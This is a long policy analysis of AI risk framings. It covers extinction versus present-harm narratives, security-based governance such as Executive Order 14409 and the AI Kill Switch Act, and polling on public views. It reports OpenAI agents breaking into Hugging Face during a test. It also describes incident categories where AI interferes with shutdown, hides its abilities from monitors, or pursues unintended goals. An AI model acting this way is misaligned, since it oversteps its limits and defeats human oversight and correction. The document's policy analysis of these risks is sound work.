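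*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

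Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. The P value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
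|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
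| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the seven figures for those harms should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of these is clearly different from zero. A critic could fairly cite the seventh, the rating of impact in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The fall did not recur in the third study, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results. That study had more participants, and each rated every statement instead of one drawn at random. Its difference and unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with its results.

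Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, but they rated the two about equal in impact. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more careful claim than the title of the paper.

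The experiments are a poor imitation of months of news, because participants answered straight after reading a few headlines. By February 2024 most of the control group had probably already heard about extinction risk, so the experiments compared people who had just been reminded of it with people who had not. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly says that the finding counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

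In 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, compared several indicators from before and after interest in extinction risk surged that spring. President Biden's October executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster during the surge than before it. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023.

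In his most ambitious analysis, Grunewald used Google searches to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected interest in fourteen other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation in the data) in interest in extinction risk went with rises of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for Bender, and a fall of 0.3 for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He mentioned copyright as the possible exception among present harms, but his figures also show a small fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that excludes zero. The searches are therefore mostly evidence against the claim that extinction risk distracts from other harms, but they do not rule it out.

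Grunewald says that each indicator is weak by itself and that his statistical model leaves out other influences. He also discloses that he stands closer to the people who worry about extinction. The main difficulty is that ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything connected with AI at the time, so grants and followers could have risen by more if nobody had mentioned extinction. A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether they would have. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so the August awards may reflect what they thought in spring. One of his indicators suggests crowding out, since three of the four Bletchley discussions about risk concerned subjects related to extinction and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international and national bodies were already dealing with those harms.

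Buolamwini's objection is about how legislators divide their time, which neither study measures. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings on AI, including one on election deepfakes and one on the views of industry insiders, but a hearing's subject doesn't show what senators dropped to make room for it. A better test would count minutes and amendments before and after May 2023 and compare them with those for another new technology that had no extinction debate.

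If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have gained attention at the Paris summit, where extinction was no longer a main topic. The joint statement did cover jobs, energy use and unequal access. But according to CSIS its signatories agreed on few concrete actions, Macron left fundamental rights out of his description of the European model, and Vance attacked European rules on online content and data protection. Attention shifted largely to investment. A new American government explains part of this, so the summit is weak evidence, but it suggests that campaigners against bias were competing with economic ambitions at least as much as with warnings of extinction.

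### Who gains from the warning?

Another objection concerns regulatory capture, which *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) defines as the process by which an industry or other special interest exerts undue influence on the agencies or lawmakers meant to regulate it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the firms they want to regulate.

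Kayser-Bril, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies use talk of extinction strategically, pointing to a future danger so large that current problems look small and only the makers of the systems seem able to handle it. He contrasts this with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He notes that von der Leyen quoted the Statement, praised the voluntary rules of American companies seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

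The argument makes two claims, one about what executives intended and one about what they gained. The evidence on their intentions is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the Statement in the same period in which, as DW reports, he threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act and then partly withdrew the threat. Companies that warned of extinction also kept building AI. But Hinton had just left his company, most of the professors had no product to protect, and Musk had expressed the fear in public by 2014, long before companies had chatbots to sell. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives saw that the story worked than that they had a secret plan. Not all companies tell that story, and the objection that it distracts from other harms can suit a company too. Meta stayed away from the Statement, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, warned in November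 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate" challenges.

A self-serving warning may still be true, so for policy it matters more who gained from the resulting rules. On that question, Kayser-Bril relies on the order of events, but his account of the speech omits von der Leyen's request that Parliament adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, which came between her quoting the Statement and praising the voluntary rules. She wanted companies in Europe to commit voluntarily to the Act's principles until it came into force. She may have weakened the Act later for other reasons, such as the concern about competitiveness that fills much of the same speech.

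Companies could gain from weak rules, or from strict ones that only large firms can afford. Critics have to say which they mean, because otherwise any outcome will seem to confirm their objection. The early American evidence fits neither well. Biden's order addressed present harms too, and *AI Snake Oil*, which is sceptical of many claims made for AI, judged it on balance good news for open models, which small developers rely on. In 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for lighter regulation, citing competition with China rather than extinction risk. Showing regulatory capture would require tracing particular clauses to particular lobbyists and comparing compliance costs for large and small firms.

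### Is it a panic fed by the press?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied technology coverage for two decades, makes the third objection in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She argues that journalists have commercial reasons to select fear of AI as a subject and rarely explain where it comes from, though she does not claim they invented it. A Guardian writer reported that an article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on best cases. A study of British headlines from early 2023 found that only 13 percent were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. Reporters also seldom mention, she writes, that a few rich donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, funded hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk.

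The evidence for a panic is weaker than the evidence for the incentives. Readership figures measure what people click on, not how much editors publish. The British figure is weak evidence about coverage of extinction, because a headline that is not positive may be about something else, such as cheating in schools. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of global coverage in which most headlines about AI were neutral, though negative ones outnumbered positive ones. When the Statement came out, CNN complained that newsrooms had treated it as just another headline and that some major ones had left it off their homepages. A year later, participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments still rated immediate harms as more likely, so any panic had not persuaded them.

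The complaint about missing context is stronger. Readers can judge a warning better if they know who funds the people giving it, and the same applies to its critics, some of whom depend on the Ford and MacArthur foundations. But knowing the donor does not settle whether the warning is correct. Freethink also reports that, as the mood shifted towards opportunity, campaigners went from talking about "human extinction" to talking about catastrophic misuse and national security. Weiss-Blatt treats this as moving the goalposts, but it could equally be an attempt to reach officials who had stopped listening to the older argument.

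## What changes when loss of control is argued as a security threat?

Since 2024, American think tanks have developed an argument that combines the national security and existential risk framings. They argue that an AI system people cannot correct or stop endangers the country, much as a hostile hacker or a stolen pathogen does, so the agencies that deal with hackers and pathogens should deal with it too. Someone making this argument does not have to persuade anyone that humanity may die out.

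### How loss of control entered the security literature

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) made it easier to argue that loss of control is a security threat by separating catastrophes from extinction. It defines a catastrophe as an event that needs the highest level of state response, that governments at first cannot manage or manage badly, and that causes large losses of life or economic strength. An existential event overwhelms every state's ability to respond and ends in extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, who wrote the report, complained that catastrophes were easy to overlook between debates about bias and debates about extinction. Their examples were dangers that security agencies already worked on, such as biological attacks, financial meltdowns and nuclear escalation.

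This definition sorts dangers by how much damage they could do, whether or not anyone intended it, so loss of control can appear on the same list as a terrorist attack. In 2024, loss of control was still a minor entry, one of about twenty issues. Drexel and Withers wanted better testing rather than a slowdown. They thought that understanding the risks could help the United States move ahead with more confidence and avoid an accident that turned the public against AI.

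Two months earlier, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) had published their *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks*. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, which left out the threat of a system pursuing its own goals. But it proposed requiring developers to get a federal licence before releasing the most powerful models, so security arguments do not always lead to light regulation.

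Loss of control is more prominent in *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), which applies a formula familiar to security analysts: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers the actors who could do harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means weak points in systems and institutions, and consequence is the resulting harm. AI may raise all three, and if each rose by half, the risk would more than triple. Loss of control is awkward to place in the formula because poor oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability, but a system that escapes as a result becomes a threat.

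Because the formula multiplies its terms, halving vulnerability lowers the risk as much as halving the threat. A pause would mainly reduce the threat, while the federation's recommendations address all three terms, from testing and model security to plans for when prevention fails. But the calculation assumes that each term can change without affecting the others. A system that got better at finding weaknesses as it became more capable would offset some of the repairs.

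In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, although the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Only one in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10 percent or more. Many must therefore think the world could survive AI outside human control, or have taken the phrase to include minor cases. When they ranked threats to the country, 72 percent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, more than chose any other threat.

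The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so the disclosure cannot have influenced the answers. But more than 93 percent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and they may worry more about AI than other security officials do. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, funded both the survey and the federation's report.

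### A voluntary review and a kill switch

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026, but called off the ceremony. He said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to the newsletter binarybreakaway (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft, and the version he signed on 2 June was narrower (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

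Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with cyberattacks. It directs agencies to strengthen their networks and prosecutors to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for finding and repairing software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified test to help decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a review before public release, which may come later than the release to partners.

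The order does not mention loss of control. A model that deceived its overseers but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from AI safety (such as building human values into systems) to AI security (such as protecting systems from attack). It also describes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that directs security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "steerable, and controllable".

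The order rules out using its review as authority for compulsory licensing, but the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that export controls remain available. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them in a directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because officials thought the safeguards against catastrophic cyberattacks were too weak. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, called this improvising with "a blunt trade instrument" and wanted procedures ready before the next emergency.

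He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. Press coverage linked the bill to the Hugging Face break-in, but its text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in may have drawn attention to the bill without prompting it.

| | AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
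| Who is covered | Companies that offer outside users a model built with over $100 million of computing power and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Developers who choose to take part |
| Duties | Keep the ability to suspend access to the model or shut it down; report incidents within 15 days | None |
| What leads to government action | A "covered incident" outside structured testing | A finding that the model has advanced hacking abilities |
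| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | None |
| What outsiders learn | Congress receives a report on each order; companies' nonpublic information is exempt from disclosure | The test is classified, and the White House has kept the framework private |

The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
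- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from those monitoring it
- pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order a proportionate response. The company has to preserve the model's weights, warn users and confirm that it has complied, which inspectors then check. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this does not suspend the order, and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

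Lieu described the response as graduated, with restrictions first and a shutdown only as a last resort. The bill lists milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version, but it only requires the Secretary to consider them when writing the rules. Lieu also wrote that officials could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", whereas the bill allows an order only once an incident has occurred. Three of the four kinds of incident require no damage, so officials could still step in before anyone was hurt.

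The bill's exclusion of structured testing is a more serious gap, because the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, the government could answer that another company's servers are not a controlled environment, and the bill does not settle the point. It also gives no explicit power to stop a training run, and it probably would not cover a company that had never offered its model to outsiders.

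### What the security argument gains

The security argument lets politicians work together without agreeing about extinction. Lieu calls himself a progressive and Moran a conservative, and neither has to take a position on superintelligence to support a shutdown power. But Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring also found support in both parties for a superintelligence ban as well as for kill switches in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), so the parties may not need security language to cooperate.

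Treating loss of control as a security threat also lets the government use agencies that already exist. The Commerce Department, for example, acted against Anthropic's models without a new law. This advantage is limited. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. A commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* saw "no obvious basis" in existing security law for forcing companies to submit models. The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues said that no institution had a way to act on a warning sign of lost control.

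Supporters can also present these measures as help for the industry. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu compared the kill switch to brakes, which "let cars go fast". The comparison should reassure a company that wants to keep building, but not someone who thinks the next generation of models is the danger.

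### Secrecy, neglected harms and the race

Officials went through the review framework with AI companies on 4 August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know the criteria, the companies taking part or the partners given early access. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared the government was quietly choosing who got a head start. Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former US AI Safety Institute, to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to unnamed sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

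There is good reason for some of this secrecy, because if officials published the test questions, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which abilities matter most. But this does not justify hiding the rules for taking part or the general criteria. Lieu's bill also keeps company information confidential, yet it requires a report to Congress after every order and the publication of voluntary standards for shutdowns.

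Some harms from AI involve no enemy and may never produce an incident. In the survey, 39 percent of respondents said they were concerned about one such harm, people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. A test of hacking abilities cannot detect that harm or a biased hiring tool. Defenders of the security argument can reply that other laws address such harms and that the argument can be broader. CNAS discusses operators who trust automated systems too much, and the Federation of American Scientists wants independent review of high-risk uses. The executive order is much narrower than either report, which suggests that officials pick the parts of the argument that fit their existing duties.

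The argument can also give governments more reason to race. CNAS considers AI catastrophes especially likely to start in China, because of hurried development, poor crisis management and censorship of accidents. An American official could conclude that the United States should build the most powerful systems first. The counterargument is that an uncontrolled system endangers the country that built it, so every government has a selfish reason for caution. CNAS itself wants international measures against catastrophes. But the counterargument works only if leaders fear their own systems as much as their rivals', and the order is mostly about outside attackers.

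### Does security use weaken safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a more fundamental objection, which applies to both framings. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, they argue that AI companies and safety organisations use talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk to replace established limits on risk with looser ones of their own.

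Khlaaf and Myers West take their standard of comparison from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr distinguished the risk that a society will tolerate from the threshold above which someone must act. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the ordinary risks of life. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers now both measure the risks and decide whether to accept them. They also say developers have borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", but dropped the requirements that came with them. If armed forces then adopt unreliable models to keep ahead of China, adversaries can exploit the models' weaknesses, and the country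 ends up less secure.

Executive Order 14409 only partly answers this objection. Officials rather than companies decide which models are covered, but they use a classified test, so the public has no say in the threshold. Lieu's bill sets its thresholds in public, but they describe incidents that have already happened and do not set an advance limit on the probability of a disaster.

Engineers can calculate a yearly death rate for a reactor with known ways of failing, but nobody can yet do this for loss of control. This is a reason for provisional thresholds, but it doesn't show that the developer should set them. Some security practitioners are also cautious about risk. Of the survey respondents who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable, and according to the survey's foreword, AI is still kept out of nuclear launch decisions.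 An agency can also test a model without using it. The link between security testing and weaker standards would be clearer if researchers found that armed forces had accepted systems that failed an older safety standard.

### Why the argument stops short of a pause

A shutdown order concerns one system that has already done something wrong. Officials can point to the incident, limit the order and lift it later. A pause stops work on models that do not exist yet, based on a forecast, and applies even to companies that have had no incident. Security agencies do act on forecasts, but usually against an opponent. When the danger may come from a domestic company that is also supposed to keep the country ahead, a 30-day review reduces the country's lead much less than a pause does.

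Testing also appeals to people who disagree about where AI is going. The Federation of American Scientists looks for policies that make sense across a range of futures. It distinguishes people who consider AI overhyped, people who expect a powerful but manageable technology, and people who expect systems that may escape control. People in all three camps can support better testing, while a pause appeals mainly to the third.

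The same evidence could support a pause if officials stopped trusting the alternatives. Only 26 percent of the practitioners thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect an AI agent exceeding its limits and restore safe behaviour, but another 48 percent said this depended entirely on implementation. Under Lieu's bill, interference with a shutdown counts as an incident, and the response is an order to shut the system down, which may no longer work by then. If tests showed that frontier models could reliably resist such orders, it would be hard to defend building stronger models by arguing that the government could switch them off.

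## Which framing moves the public?

Officials can adopt a shutdown power or a testing scheme without much pressure from voters, but legislators are unlikely to impose a pause unless many people demand it, because it would cost large companies a lot of money. Campaigners have therefore tested which warnings about AI make people want to act. Pollsters have asked how fast AI should develop and how much it matters to stay ahead of China.

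### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

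Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that this held across all demographics, but in their detailed results existential risk was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

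Three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say about a subject. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning respondents picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A different warning about extinction might also have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

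The scores are also relative. Respondents had to pick a winner and a loser every time, so the scores don't show how many people each theme's messages moved, and there was no control group that saw no messages. Nobody signed a petition either, so respondents were in effect predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore lead to less action than its score suggests.

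Opinions can be a poor guide to behaviour, even in a controlled experiment. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people on various subjects. The models changed people's attitudes and their behaviour, such as whether they signed real petitions, but the researchers found no evidence that the two effects were correlated.

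The six themes did not include competition with China. Weapons of mass destruction was the theme closest to the national-security framing, and it appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The test therefore compares extinction mostly with everyday harms.

### Warnings about extinction still raise concern

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to raise awareness of existential risks, tested seven news items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Participants rated their concern about existential risk from AI on a scale from 0 to 10 and estimated the likelihood of extinction, both before and after reading or watching one item.

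| News item | Change in mean concern | Change in mean estimate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on AI "going rogue" | +1.5 | about +8 points |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on why experiments must pause | +1.5 | +9 points |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | +1.3 | +9 points |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | +1.3 | +11 points |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | +1.3 | about +4 points |
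| Fox News, article | +0.9 | about +4 points |
| Fox News, video | +0.7 | about +8 points |

Concern rose after every item, and the Observatory suggested that trusted outlets were more persuasive. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, against 55 to 62 percent for Fox News. But the items also had different speakers and arguments, so the test cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of those differences. Groups of 50 are also too small to rank items with scores as close as 1.3 and 1.5.

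The larger problem is that participants answered the same questions twice in one sitting, with no control group and no follow-up. Some may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected, and others may have forgotten the item within a week. The Observatory also asked participants about a moratorium on AI development and whether they would vote for one. It published those answers separately, but they have the same weaknesses.

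*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used a similar design at a longer event that year, a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Of the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, 96 percent said afterwards that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority. Among newcomers to the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and none raised it.

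People who spend an evening at such a talk are not typical voters, and the experts' answers suggest that the effect may be limited to people who have not yet heard the arguments. Hoes and Gilardi, who did use a control group, found that headlines about extinction raised concern only slightly. Together, the studies suggest that an extinction warning can worry people who pay attention to it. Campaigners also have to get people's attention, and the comparison with jobs and children is more relevant to that.

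### Did the incidents of 2026 change this?

The message test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious, an American research firm, ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, one in late July, before details of the break-in became known, and one in August, after they had (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

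In July the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and both groups now took catastrophic risks seriously. If this finding is right, part of extinction's poor score in 2025 came from a lack of examples.

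But the focus groups are weak evidence for that. Engagious published no scores or group sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The script also began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, so the story of the break-in did not have to hold people's attention by itself.

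Engagious tested six measures, including incident reports, kill switches and stronger export controls on chips, but not a pause. Participants had supported all six in July whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only these measures may not need to mention extinction, though one who wants a pause might need to.

A national poll in October 2026 suggests that the break-in did little to change the order of public worries. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 percent saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. Fewer people saw a high risk of human extinction than of any other harm reported, at 33 percent overall, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans. A third of adults is still a large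 group, and some of them may care more about a small chance of extinction than a large chance of being hacked.

### Does the China argument win people over?

Few studies compare the two framings directly. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came close when they asked American voters whether they agreed with quotations, without naming the speakers. About 60 percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's that AI works against the working man. For the statement by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that the country must do everything to help its companies "win", 35 percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed. The report comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws.

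The Pope's statement is much easier to accept than the other two because people can agree with it without giving anything up. None of the three is about extinction, and Sacks's quotation does not name China. Still, the figures show that more people support the argument for winning than oppose it when they hear it alone.

Other pollsters made respondents choose between caution and leading in AI. Their results appear in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Napolitan News Service (2026), Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) and Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), which reports Change Research's results.

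| Poll | Cautious option | Competitive option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, 9–10 March 2026, 1,000 voters | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead is the bigger risk | 43% to 33%, 23% not sure |
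| Blue Rose Research, 11 March 2026, 6,594 people | Help workers who lose jobs, even if this limits tech profits | Help companies outcompete the world, even if jobs disappear | 58% to 20%, 22% not sure |
| Swartz, 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead may go to China | Fewer rules, to keep the lead | Majority for stricter rules |

The cautious side came out ahead each time, but the wording made a large difference. The Fox News question mentioned no downside to caution. Napolitan's question stated the downside and offered "not sure" as an answer, and 43 percent chose caution. Excluding undecided respondents raises that to 57 percent, consistent with the majority Swartz reports. Blue Rose Research included job losses in the competitive option, which makes that option hard to choose. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calls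 the Blue Rose report a messaging document for the Democratic Party. The Blue Rose report's last slide does rank topics by how much they increase support for Democrats.

An older survey by America's New Majority Project found that 66 percent of respondents favored limiting rapid AI development and 19 percent favored allowing it. The project also concluded that the prospect of Chinese leadership can soften support for limits. The race argument therefore seems to persuade some people without producing a majority for rapid development. But respondents encountered the argument for only a few seconds, while opponents of a pause could repeat it for months in a real campaign.

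Many people want both AI safety and a national lead in AI. Swartz reports that in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities favoured both stricter rules at home and keeping America's lead over China. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar preference in an experiment in seven countries. Respondents chose between sets of rules and, on average, favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones, most clearly for military AI.

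All these choices concern regulation. A person can accept strict testing even if it means a smaller lead, and still oppose stopping development while China continues.

### Why "too fast" does not mean "stop"

The easiest figure for supporters of a pause to cite is the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Asked whether AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, 64 percent said too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

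Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share holding that view at 63 percent in February. YouGov got the same figure on 25–27 July, just after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% |
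| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The three polls are not strictly comparable. Pew recorded 16 percent as not sure, while the AP-NORC answers add up to 99 percent, leaving almost no room for undecided people. Results in other polls ranged more widely, from 57 percent in the Blue Rose Research report to 71 percent in an Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Still, these figures show no sign that the summer's incidents produced a surge of opposition. Many people already held this view, and most participants in the Engagious groups had not heard about the break-in by August.

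People who say AI is developing "too fast" may want different remedies, such as a pause, stricter rules, job protection or time to get used to the technology. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Some of this concern may not be about AI, since Blue Rose Research found that 57 percent of Americans thought the world in general was moving too fast for them to keep up.

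CBS News surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, and its *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They shared a fear central to the existential-risk framing but rejected its most drastic remedy. Slowing development is closer to pacing than to a pause, though "slow" could mean anything from an extra month of testing to a cap on computing power.

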